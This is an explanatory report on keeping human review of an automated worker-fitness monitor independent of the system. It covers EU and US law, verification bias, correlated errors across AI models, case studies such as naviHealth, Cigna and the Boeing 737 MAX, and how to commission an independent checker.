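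Article 26 covers the employer, which the Act calls the deployer. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. A clinician whom a shift manager can overrule does not have that authority. Support should include time, so an employer that pays for 130 hours of review when 650 flags need 325 would struggle to show that it had provided enough.

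The Act requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, so one reviewer is enough for a stand-down. At least two competent people must separately verify a biometric match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

#### Does anyone have to check the overseers?

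No article requires an employer to test its reviewers or have an outsider examine their decisions, though several come close. Employers must monitor how a high-risk system operates, keep its logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents. These duties concern the system, so an employer could fulfil them without checking whether its clinicians were right. The logs would at least let a checker see what the system had reported about each person.

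National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act. They can demand documents, order corrections and fine an employer that breaches its duties as a deployer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An authority could ask how the employer knows that its reviewers are competent, and an employer that had never tested them would struggle to show that they are. But the Act sets no schedule for such inspections, so an authority may not ask until after an accident or a complaint.

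Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe the oversight arrangements in the assessment and submit it to the authority. The assessment covers only planned oversight, which may differ from what reviewers do later.

The EU AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system, but not to get their agreement. National law can go further. German works councils have a right of co-determination over technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance, so a works council could make its consent conditional on regular outside checks of the reviewers.

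### "Meaningful" involvement under the GDPR

The GDPR already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One lost shift may not be significant, but repeated stand-downs or the loss of a licence probably would be. The article allows exceptions, but these are narrower for health data, and a fitness score may well count as health data. The employer would then need the worker's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, and regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse when their employer asks. Most employers will therefore want a person to make the decision.

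The reviewer's involvement has to be meaningful rather than a token gesture. Europe's data protection authorities explained in guidelines revised in 2018 that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A fully qualified physician who confirms flags by looking only at the score would fail this test. The authorities also want organizations to record in their data protection impact assessment how far people are involved and at what stage. A checker can compare that record with what reviewers actually do.

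Two Court of Justice judgments make it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by pointing to a human reviewer. In the first, from December 2023, the German credit agency SCHUFA had argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor that scores workers could be making the decision if the employer's reviewers hardly ever depart from its scores. It is less clear how the judgment applies to an employer that runs the system itself.

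The judgment makes the override rate relevant as legal evidence. Reviewers who overturn 490 of 650 flags are plainly not drawing strongly on the system, and reviewers who confirm all 650 probably are. As with the Indian airlines, the rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewers were right.

The second judgment, from February 2025, concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used their data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might help. If a company claims the details are a trade secret, it must give them to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

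If an automated decision falls under Article 22, a flagged worker could ask, for instance, whether three fewer slow responses would have meant a pass. The employer can answer only if it recorded the threshold that applied at the time.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, goes further than either law in its advice. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which does not claim to interpret the law, recommends treating a system as if it decided alone whenever people rely heavily on its recommendations. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues: reviewers need a way to intervene, relevant information, the freedom to disagree, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS also calls for regular external audits of how far reviewers depend on the system, a check missing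 from the AI Act.

### Protection for reviewers who disagree

Reviewers with formal authority to override an AI system may not be free to use it. The EDPS describes a Polish employment service that sorted job seekers by algorithm between 2014 and 2019. Advisers could override the results, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared scrutiny from above. The AI Act protects whistle-blowers who report breaches, but it does not specifically protect a reviewer whose manager objects to their overrides.

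Article 10 of the EU's Platform Work Directive requires digital labour platforms to evaluate the effects of decisions that their automated systems made or supported. They must do this at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. Because the evaluation includes decisions that people made with a system's help, it comes closer than anything in the AI Act to a regular check on reviewers. Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee the systems and give them the authority to override decisions, and may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalize them for doing their job.

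Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers businesses such as ride-hailing and food delivery platforms, so it would not protect a clinician in a control room. An employer could write the same protection into the clinician's contract.

### US federal and state law

The United States has no general federal law corresponding to Article 14. The Americans with Disabilities Act allows medical examinations of employees only if they are job-related and consistent with business necessity, and it requires employers to keep the results confidential. It does not regulate how a reviewer treats an automated result.

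From January 2027, businesses must comply with California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in matters such as assigning work or suspending someone. A person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret the output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. This closely resembles the European test of meaningful involvement. California's employment discrimination rules also include a warning that automated measures of reaction time may disadvantage people with certain disabilities. Neither set of rules requires an employer to test its reviewers.

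### The criticism that oversight is an impossible task

In 1983, before any of these laws, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the basic objection to having people monitor automation. Employers install automation because it does a job better than people, then ask a person to make sure it is working properly. That person cannot check each step in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, so Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

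In 2022, after surveying 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, the legal scholar Ben Green argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, and that requiring oversight anyway makes faulty systems look acceptable. The reviewer may also take the blame for failures that better design or more staff would have prevented.

The EDPS paper contains evidence on both ability and motive. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This could mean that officers deferred to the system or that it was usually right. An experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending is more troubling. Participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put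 their company's interests before fairness. A clinician whose employer is short of controllers might be similarly tempted to put the employer's interests first.

Defenders of oversight reply that it was never meant to be the only safeguard. Article 14 directs it particularly at risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy. The legal scholar Johann Laux, whose proposals the EDPS describes, wants institutions designed on the assumption that overseers may be biased or mistaken. His measures include fixed terms for overseers, decisions by more than one person, and published tests of how well oversight performs.

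Bainbridge's objection also depends on the reviewer having no better information than the system. A reviewer who examines the flagged person does have better information, so the job is difficult but not impossible. The objection holds in full for the other 9,350 shifts a month in the control room, because no clinician could examine everyone who passes.

### Why appeals reveal false alarms but almost never misses

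A right to contest decisions is a limited check on reviewers. It seems to take the employer little effort, since workers report the mistakes, but as with hearings in the US Human Reliability Program, only people who lose something have a reason to appeal. An impaired controller who stays on duty may not realize that anything is wrong, and has little to gain by saying so. The passengers and neighbours who bear the risk don't know that a decision was made.

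Appeals can give the employer lopsided evidence about a reviewer's mistakes. In the earlier example, the reviewer correctly classifies 80% of flagged people. After the review, 98 fit people a month are off duty and 72 impaired people are still working. If half of the 98 appeal and win, the employer learns of 49 cases in which the reviewer was too strict and none in which the reviewer was too lenient. Yet if a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the 72 misses cause about 94% of the total harm.

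Data protection rights have the same limitation. Article 22 protects people from decisions that harm them, and people left on duty do not normally feel harmed.

Appeals are an incomplete record even of false alarms. Many people won't contest the loss of one shift, especially if they keep their pay or fear being seen as difficult. Some who do appeal were impaired, but have slept by the time anyone hears the case. An appeal body that looks only at the original score and the reviewer's notes may be unable to distinguish them from people who were wrongly flagged.

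Misses are usually discovered in other ways, such as through an accident, a random test or a worried colleague. The AI Act helps a little, because anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, including a colleague or union that thinks the reviewers are too lenient, can complain to a market surveillance authority. But colleagues can report only what they notice, and on a night shift the people most likely to notice that a controller is exhausted are often exhausted too.

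## How reviews come to rest on the system's own outputs

An appeal body that reads only the score and notes based on it cannot discover that the score was wrong. Clinical reviewers, committees and checkers can end up in the same position without anyone deciding that they should. A check is independent of the system to the extent that it misjudges different people than the system does. It loses that independence when the system supplies the evidence for the check or determines what counts as a right answer. Adding layers of review with the same weakness does not restore independence.

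### Five routes to dependence

#### Reviewers see only flagged cases

In the invented control room, the clinical reviewers see only the 650 people flagged each month under setting A, so even perfect reviewers could not raise sensitivity above 80%. Their careful notes and hundreds of overturned flags would still look like evidence of thorough oversight.

A similar problem arises when the system's own confidence score decides which outputs a person sees. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested this with 1,200 questions that MPs had put to British prime ministers. GPT-4o sorted the questions into policy topics under eight plausible set-ups, and in each one a hypothetical rule sent any output scoring below 0.99 to a human reviewer. The share sent for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. In the set-up with the lowest share, the outputs that skipped review were 68.7% accurate, against 68.5% for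 all outputs, so the rule sent hardly any of the errors to a reviewer. Yorke cautions that the software may have read some scores before the model reached its answer, so the result applies to this way of extracting scores, not to AI confidence in general.

An employer can check whether a review relies only on the system's own outputs by asking for one reviewed case that the system did not flag. If nobody can produce one, the reviewers have no information about what the system missed.

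#### Past decisions become the labels

The cheapest labels for validating a system are in the employer's own records, where "impaired" means that a reviewer confirmed a flag and "fit" covers everyone else. Suppose the control room's reviewers are perfect. They confirm the 160 correct flags and overturn the other 490, but the 40 misses enter the records as fit because nobody examined them:

| | In reality | In the employer's records |
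|---|---|---|
| Impaired people | 200 | 160 |
| Impaired people flagged | 160 | 160 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 100% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% |

Medical statisticians call this verification bias. If the reviewers instead confirmed all 650 flags without checking them, the recorded specificity would also be 100%, and the system would appear to make no errors.

These labels also make an improved system look worse. A new version that caught 20 of the 40 misses would appear to have raised 20 extra false alarms. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) observed both effects in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* when they used one model's answers to mark other models' work. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the marker, because shared mistakes counted as correct, and understated the scores of more accurate models.

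Leaving out difficult cases can also make a system look more accurate than it is. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the main set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels changed. An employer that excluded disputed flags from its validation as "unclear" might see a similar gain.

A reported sensitivity close to 100% should make a checker suspicious. The checker can test it by seeing whether the validation data include any impaired people whom the system failed to flag.

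#### Reviewers are assessed on agreement

Managers may treat a reviewer's agreement with the system as a measure of consistency or competence. But under setting A, a perfect reviewer would agree with only about 25% of flags. A 90% agreement target would let that reviewer overturn at most 65 flags a month, leaving at least 425 fit people off duty. Less explicit pressure, such as requiring a manager's approval for every override but not for confirmations, can also discourage reviewers from overturning flags.

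If the override rate drops just after a new target or form is introduced, while the system and the workforce have stayed the same, the reviewers are probably responding to that change. Individual reviewers' override rates that cluster just inside a permitted limit suggest the same.

#### Summaries and second opinions share a source with the score

A busy reviewer may read an AI summary of the case instead of the full record, or ask another AI tool for a second opinion. If that tool uses the same model or comes from the same vendor as the system under review, it may miss the same things. A summary can also make weak evidence look stronger. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective paper without new data, uses the term "uncertainty laundering" for turning a weakly supported output into a polished document that no longer shows the doubt. For example,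 a score one point over the threshold could reach the clinician as a fluent paragraph about reduced alertness, with no mention of how close the score was.

Agreement between versions of one model is weak evidence that their answer is right. All eight of Yorke's set-ups gave the same label to 908 questions, but the human coders had chosen a different label for 191 of those (21%). The human coders may have been wrong in some cases, since many questions touch on several topics.

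The employer should ask which model each tool uses, because brand names can mislead. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Identical mistakes on cases with known answers are therefore a more reliable sign of whether two tools share a model than the vendors' names.

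#### Checkers read the reviewers' dashboard

Suppose the control room's system drifts from setting A to setting B, which improves every figure on the dashboard but doubles the number of misses. The reviewers report an improvement, the checker looks at the same dashboard and agrees, and the committee receives two favourable reports based on one set of figures. If the dashboard also leaves out people whom the system failed to score, the reviewers and the checker may not know about them.

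Kasneci and Kasneci write that human review can be nominal when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. A checker can have ample time and authority and still lack evidence. Tracing each figure in the checker's report to its origin can reveal this. If every figure comes from the system's database, the checker has confirmed little more than that the reviewers copied the numbers correctly.

### How much a second check adds

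An employer can look for people the system missed by applying a second check to every shift, including those the system didn't flag. The second check is less useful the more often it misses the same people as the system.

Let a be the share of impaired people whom the system misses and b the share whom the second check misses. For each impaired person, record a 1 for a miss and a 0 for a catch. The covariance of the two records is P(both miss) − ab, and their standard deviations are √(a(1−a)) and √(b(1−b)). The correlation r is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, which rearranges to:

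P(both miss) = ab + r√(a(1−a)b(1−b))

In the control room, the system misses 20% of the 200 impaired people. If the second check misses 30% and the errors are independent (r = 0), the probability that both miss an impaired person is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 12 people. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the probability rises to 0.06 + 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.152, or about 30 people.

| Error correlation r | Missed by both, out of 200 | System's misses that the second check catches |
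|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 28 |
| 0.25 | 21 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.76 | 40 | 0 |

With these miss rates, r cannot exceed about 0.76, which it reaches when the second check misses all 40 of the people the system missed, plus 20 others. If the second check only repeats the system's score, its miss rate becomes the system's, so a and b are both 0.2, r is 1, and both miss the same 40 people.

The correlation between a second check's errors and the system's can also determine whether the check is worth adding. Suppose the second check has a specificity of 95%, like the system, and the employer stands down anyone flagged by either. If their errors are independent among both impaired and fit people, the second check catches 28 more impaired people and adds about 466 false alarms, or 17 for each extra catch. If the correlation is 0.5 in both groups, it catches about 10 more and adds 233 false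 alarms, or 24 for each extra catch. A committee that considers one miss as bad as 20 false alarms should accept the independent check and reject the correlated one, even though both are equally accurate when tested alone.

A completely different method can still make errors that correlate with the system's, because some impaired people are harder for anyone to detect. Suppose half of the 200 are visibly exhausted and the other half hide it well. The system misses 5% of the first half and 35% of the second, and a clinician misses 10% and 50%. The overall miss rates are still 20% and 30%. Even if the two make unrelated errors within each half, they both miss the same 18 people instead of 12, a correlation of about 0.16.

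### How far different AI models make the same errors

The measurements below come from AI models, mostly LLMs, answering questions with known answers, not from fitness monitors. They are most useful to an employer considering whether to use one AI model to check another.

Kim and colleagues analysed two public leaderboards, together covering more than 350 models. On one, which used four-option questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions and found that the models that failed a question chose the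 same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Those percentages are not values of r. The only wrong answer about an impaired person is that they are fit, so two checks that both fail always agree. For misses, it matters whether both checks fail on the same people. The Colombian results look better on that measure, because at least one of the 15 models was right on all but five questions, or 98.4%. But an employer would not know which model to believe. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to correlated errors, though the vote also gave equal weight to some weak models, the worst of which scored 57.7%.

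The closest figure to r comes from *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026), which tested seven AI systems on 32 patient cases, nearly all with medical images. Pairs of systems both passed or both failed 74.4% of the time, compared with the 66.8% expected if they failed independently, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.23. If the control room's two checks had the same correlation, both would miss about 20 of the 200 impaired people, compared with 12 if the checks were independent and 40 if one check just repeated the score.

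Sharma and colleagues conclude that asking a second vendor "is not really a second opinion". Their figures support the milder conclusion that a second vendor helps less than one would hope. All seven systems failed the same 11 cases, compared with about six expected if failures had been independent. The researchers also chose cases they expected the systems to fail, did not test physicians for comparison, and may sell evaluations based on the unpublished cases.

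Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, show how shared errors would look to a reviewer. They tested models in groups of three on 200 written radiology questions. All three chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of questions without reference material, and on 6.5% when given passages from a medical reference site. In those cases, a clinician who consulted all three would have seen them agree on the wrong answer. Dangerous errors were concentrated in a few questions. On the worst 15, more than half of the 34 models chose an option that could have led to serious harm or mismanagement.

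Better evidence made a larger difference in that study. When the models received a clinician's written explanation, the average rate of such high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. The clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote the explanations, so this is the largest reduction good evidence could produce, and real notes would reduce errors less.

Choosing a second model from another company reduces the overlap in errors but doesn't eliminate it. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same basic design tended to share more errors. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, even when they came from different companies, so upgrading both tools could make them less independent. This may be partly because accurate models get only the hardest questions wrong.

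Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which models would fail together. They measured how much better a compression program could shrink two models' responses together than separately, as a sign of shared patterns in how the models produce text. They compared 38 models on ten sets of test questions, using a measure of shared failure that is 0 at chance and 1 at its maximum. It averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar, so even the least similar pairs failed together more than chance would predict. How far two models' responses differed in meaning made almost no difference to how much they failed together. A clinician therefore can't judge whether two AI opinions are independent by how much they differ in meaning.

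*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a much higher figure, an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The 0.77 should not be used in the formula for misses, because it measures the size and direction of errors in probability forecasts, and part of it may reflect unexpected events that made every model's forecast wrong at once.

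### Three cases outside staff monitoring

#### naviHealth's length-of-stay predictions

UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth in 2020. NaviHealth's nH Predict model projects how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, and UnitedHealth's insurance arm has used it for Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of US public health insurance for older people. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, an investigation by the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. For a projected 20-day stay, the margin would be about five hours. A lawsuit by patients and their families cites STAT and, according to Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, alleges that the company disciplined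 and dismissed employees who did not follow the model.

UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only as "a guide". UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies nearly all the allegations but admits some facts about individual patients. For instance, it admits that Gene Lokken went to hospital in 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle, and that his plan did not cover the services he received after it denied coverage.

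The case has not reached trial. In February 2025, the court dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith (Becker's Payer Issues, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). The plaintiffs argue that the plan documents promised decisions by clinicians. The court allowed them to seek internal records because of that alleged promise, according to *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026). In March 2026, a magistrate judge granted all or part of their requests in six of seven categories (Becker's Hospital Review, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The order covers records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' judgment.

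The court has not certified the case as a class action. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may move. On 1 September, the court let the companies amend their defence, gave the plaintiffs more time for expert evidence and told both sides to propose a further extension (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026).

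If STAT's report is accurate, the case shows how assessing staff on agreement can lead them to treat a prediction as an instruction. This could also corrupt the labels, because a patient who goes home when payment stops has a recorded stay close to the predicted one, which then looks like evidence that the model was right. The comparison with staff monitoring is weaker because the incentives differ. An insurer saves money when its staff follow a short prediction, while an employer that follows a flag loses a worker for the shift and may prefer its reviewers to clear people. Patients also know when they have lost coverage, whereas people affected by a miss in staff monitoring don't know that it happened.

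#### Cigna's bulk claim denials

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation into PxDx, a system the insurer Cigna used to compare the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and procedures it would cover for that diagnosis. When the two did not match, a company doctor could reject the claim without opening the patient's file, and could sign many rejections at once. Internal documents showed that doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, a speed at which one clinician would finish the control room's 650 flags in 13 minutes.

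Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple tool for matching codes on common, low-cost procedures, did not use AI, and sped up payment to doctors. The company also said that the checks took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. Patients filed a proposed class action in California in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some claims and allowed others to proceed.

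The reported practice shows why a physician's signature is poor evidence of review. The doctors saw the cases the software had selected and reportedly added no evidence of their own. A checker would have seen the problem by dividing the hours worked by the number of decisions, but not by counting signatures, because none were missing.

PxDx applied a fixed list, so nobody had to ask how a threshold had adjusted itself. A wrongly rejected claim also leaves a medical file that someone can reopen months later, but a flagged controller's condition may have changed by the next morning. An employer that allows bulk sign-off may therefore never be able to find out which decisions were wrong.

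#### The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In its safety assessment, Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and counter it with a procedure they already knew.

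The US National Transportation Safety Board examined that assumption in a September 2019 report and found that Boeing had reproduced the nose-down movement in a simulator but not the sensor failure behind it, which would also have set off several other cockpit warnings. The crews in the accidents did not respond as Boeing had assumed. A year later, the Democratic majority of the House Transportation Committee reported that official guidance assumed a response within four seconds. A Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

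The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees and accepted the company's assessment. Its approval therefore looked like an independent check but relied on Boeing's assumption about pilots. The agency at first said it had followed its normal certification process. It later required Boeing to redesign MCAS and airlines to retrain pilots before the aircraft could fly again in the United States. It also said it would work with the committee on improvements. Boeing said it had learned hard lessons and changed its safety practices.

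In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had been deceptive about MCAS with the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to compensate airlines. In November 2025, a federal judge in Texas dismissed the criminal charge at the Justice Department's request, and families of the victims then challenged the dismissal in an appeals court.

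A governance committee takes a similar risk if it approves a threshold on the untested assumption that clinicians will catch the false alarms. But the FAA approved one design before it entered service, while the control room makes 10,000 decisions a month and can test its assumptions as it goes. Boeing also withheld evidence that already existed, whereas an employer's checker may find that nobody has ever collected evidence about the people the system did not flag.

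## Arranging a review that is independent of the system

An employer that wants to learn about the people its system did not flag needs a checker who can obtain new evidence about them and report it without being punished or ignored. This requires four kinds of independence, and employers tend to arrange the ones that are easiest to show on an organization chart.

### Four kinds of independence

A checker is independent in employment if they do not work for, or report to, anyone who runs the system, reviews its flags or approved its threshold. They are financially independent if their income does not depend on a favourable finding. A consultant who hopes to sell the vendor other services is not financially independent, even if they have no contract yet.

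A checker's data is independent if it is gathered without relying on the system's scores, its selection of cases, or notes that reviewers wrote after seeing a score. A checker's method is independent if it tends to misjudge different people than the system does. Independent data can still come from a method that isn't independent. A second reaction-time test, for example, produces new results but may pass the same tired people, because they can rouse themselves for three minutes.

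Suppose the invented control room hires a retired physician who has never worked for the company or the vendor. The physician reports to the company's board and receives a fixed fee from a fund run jointly by the employer and the union. Nobody could reasonably object to these terms. Each month, the physician receives the 650 flagged cases, with their scores and the clinical reviewers' notes, and judges them using the vendor's guide to interpreting scores.

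One month, the reviewers confirm all 650 flags and the physician disputes 10. The board hears that an outside expert agreed with 98% of the decisions. But 490 of the flags were false alarms, so the reviewers and the physician both accepted at least 480 of them. The physician also had no chance to catch the system's 40 misses, because they were never in the file.

A company employee who used a different method to test a random sample of everyone on duty would probably find some of those misses, but the employee's manager could suppress the results. A checker with independent data and methods can find errors, and other people are more likely to hear about them if the checker's employment and funding are also independent.

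### What existing arrangements achieve

#### Retesting a split specimen

In US transport drug testing, a worker can have a second laboratory check a positive result. J. J. Keller's *Split specimen procedures* explains that the collector pours at least 30 millilitres of the worker's urine into one bottle and at least 15 into another. The first laboratory tests the larger sample and leaves the other bottle sealed. If the medical review officer confirms the result, the worker can ask for a second federally certified laboratory to test the sealed bottle.

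The federal rule, eCFR's *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (2000), requires the second laboratory to report directly and only to the medical review officer. If that laboratory does not find the drug, it must run further tests to try to find out why, and it may send the specimen to a third laboratory. When the retest fails to support the original result, the officer must cancel the test and notify the Department of Transportation, whose *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Appendix F* specifies what that report must contain. The department can therefore notice if retests repeatedly fail to support one laboratory's results.

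The officer must also cancel the test if the second bottle is missing, and the worker then gives a new specimen under direct observation. An employer could apply the same principle to fitness flags by not counting a flag against a worker unless it had kept the baseline and software version used to produce it.

The retest is a strong check on the first laboratory but not on the rest of the process. Both bottles come from one specimen and one collector, so a mix-up at the collection site would affect both. The rule also forbids employers to disregard a positive result because of a DNA test or a negative result from the worker's own doctor.

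The second laboratory also ignores the cutoff, the concentration at which a specimen counts as positive, and looks for the drug at any detectable level. This makes sense because some drugs break down in storage, but the retest then confirms only that the drug was present, not that the first specimen reached the cutoff. Like appeals, retests never reveal a miss.

An employer could keep the raw recording, such as the time of each tap or the video, and have another laboratory score it again. That would catch software faults but not a test that measures the wrong thing. A controller's alertness can't be preserved for later testing, so to check the person, someone would have to run a different test within minutes of the flag.

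#### Levels of independence in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, sets how independent an assessor must be according to the harm that a failure could cause. It distinguishes three levels. An independent person takes no part in the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organization has separate management and other resources.

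| Worst likely consequence | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| Minor injury | Person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | Person or department |
| Several deaths | Department or organization |
| Very many deaths | Organization |

Where the table gives two options, the choice depends on factors such as how new and complex the design is and how much experience the company has with similar designs. An AI-set threshold is new to most employers and changes over time, so an employer should choose the independent organization for a control room where an error could kill several people. A separate table in the standard covers the design of the hardware and software, and the level it sets depends on how reliable the safety function must be.

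The standard may not cover a fitness monitor that only advises a supervisor, and setting A would fall well short of its reliability targets. Even the lowest target for a rarely needed safety function requires it to fail less than one time in ten, whereas setting A misses one impaired person in five. An employer can still follow the standard's principle of requiring more independence as the possible harm grows.

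The three levels describe where the assessor works. An outside organization would meet the highest level even if it judged a fitness monitor only by the vendor's test results, so an employer that uses the levels must add its own requirements for data and method. The standard allows a large company to use an internal group as the independent organization if the group has its own management and resources. This helps where outside experts are scarce, although the company still pays both the assessors and the people whose work they assess.

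#### "Effective challenge" in bank supervision

US bank supervisors have focused on whether criticism of a model leads to changes. They called this "effective challenge" in 2011 guidance that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted in 2017. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines it as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

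Challengers have better incentives when they are separate from the developers and their pay reflects the quality of their criticism. Competence includes technical skill and knowledge of the business. Influence requires explicit authority, standing in the organization and support from senior managers. The FDIC version suggests looking for "a pattern of actual instances" in which validation led to appropriate changes. A checker could ask the control room's committee for a list of such changes. If the list is empty after five years, every threshold may have been right, but the committee should be able to show evidence of that.

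The 2011 guidance also warns that a model's users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. For example, a shift manager who is short of staff will complain about false alarms but probably not about misses.

Its advice on overrides applies less well here. Under that advice, a high override rate often meant that a bank's model needed revision. But under setting A, perfect reviewers would overturn 75% of flags, and the committee may have intended this when it accepted many false alarms to avoid misses. The advice to track how overrides turn out is more useful, because tracking shows whether the reviewers improved on the system.

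On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old guidance. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), confirms that the new text supersedes the Federal Reserve's 2011 version.

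The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still calls for effective challenge by people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. But it drops several specific expectations, including a review of each model at least once a year and the analysis of overrides. The agencies now write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on organizational structure. The physician who rereads the control room's flagged cases shows why that is partly right. Still, it is a poor reason to let the vendor's own staff do the checking, since rigorous people can have a reason to keep quiet.

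The guidance is also less binding. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), banks will not face supervisory criticism for not following it, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance defines model risk as financial harm, so an employer using it would have to extend the definition to cover harm to people.

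It excludes generative AI, such as LLMs, and agentic AI, which acts with some autonomy. On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a separate framework for its examiners that covers both but creates no new requirements for banks. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that examiners may consider whether overseers have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. They may also consider whether a single validation is enough for a system that changes through updates. The same question applies to a threshold that adjusts itself. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that banks should consider keeping records to reconstruct significant AI actions and having procedures to suspend a system.

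### Commissioning the review

An employer can write all four kinds of independence into its contract with the checker. The contract should cover scope, appointment and removal, access, the reference standard, the power to suspend a threshold, and publication.

**Scope.** The checker should estimate how many impaired people the system misses, how often clinical reviewers reach the wrong decision, and whether the threshold still matches the committee's cost ratio. The review should include staff whom the system failed to score. The checker should write down the questions, sample sizes and analysis plan before seeing any results, so that nobody can drop an awkward question later. Reviewing yearly and after any major update would follow the old bank guidance. The checker may recommend a different threshold but shouldn't design it, because the checker would then be reviewing their own work the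 next year.

**Appointment and removal.** The checker has little real independence if the manager responsible for the system can dismiss them. It would be better for the board and the workers' representatives to appoint the checker jointly, for a fixed term (three years, for example) and at a fee set in advance. Removing the checker would require both parties' agreement and a written reason, to be included in the next report. The checker should disclose any work for the vendor and accept none for a period after the term ends.

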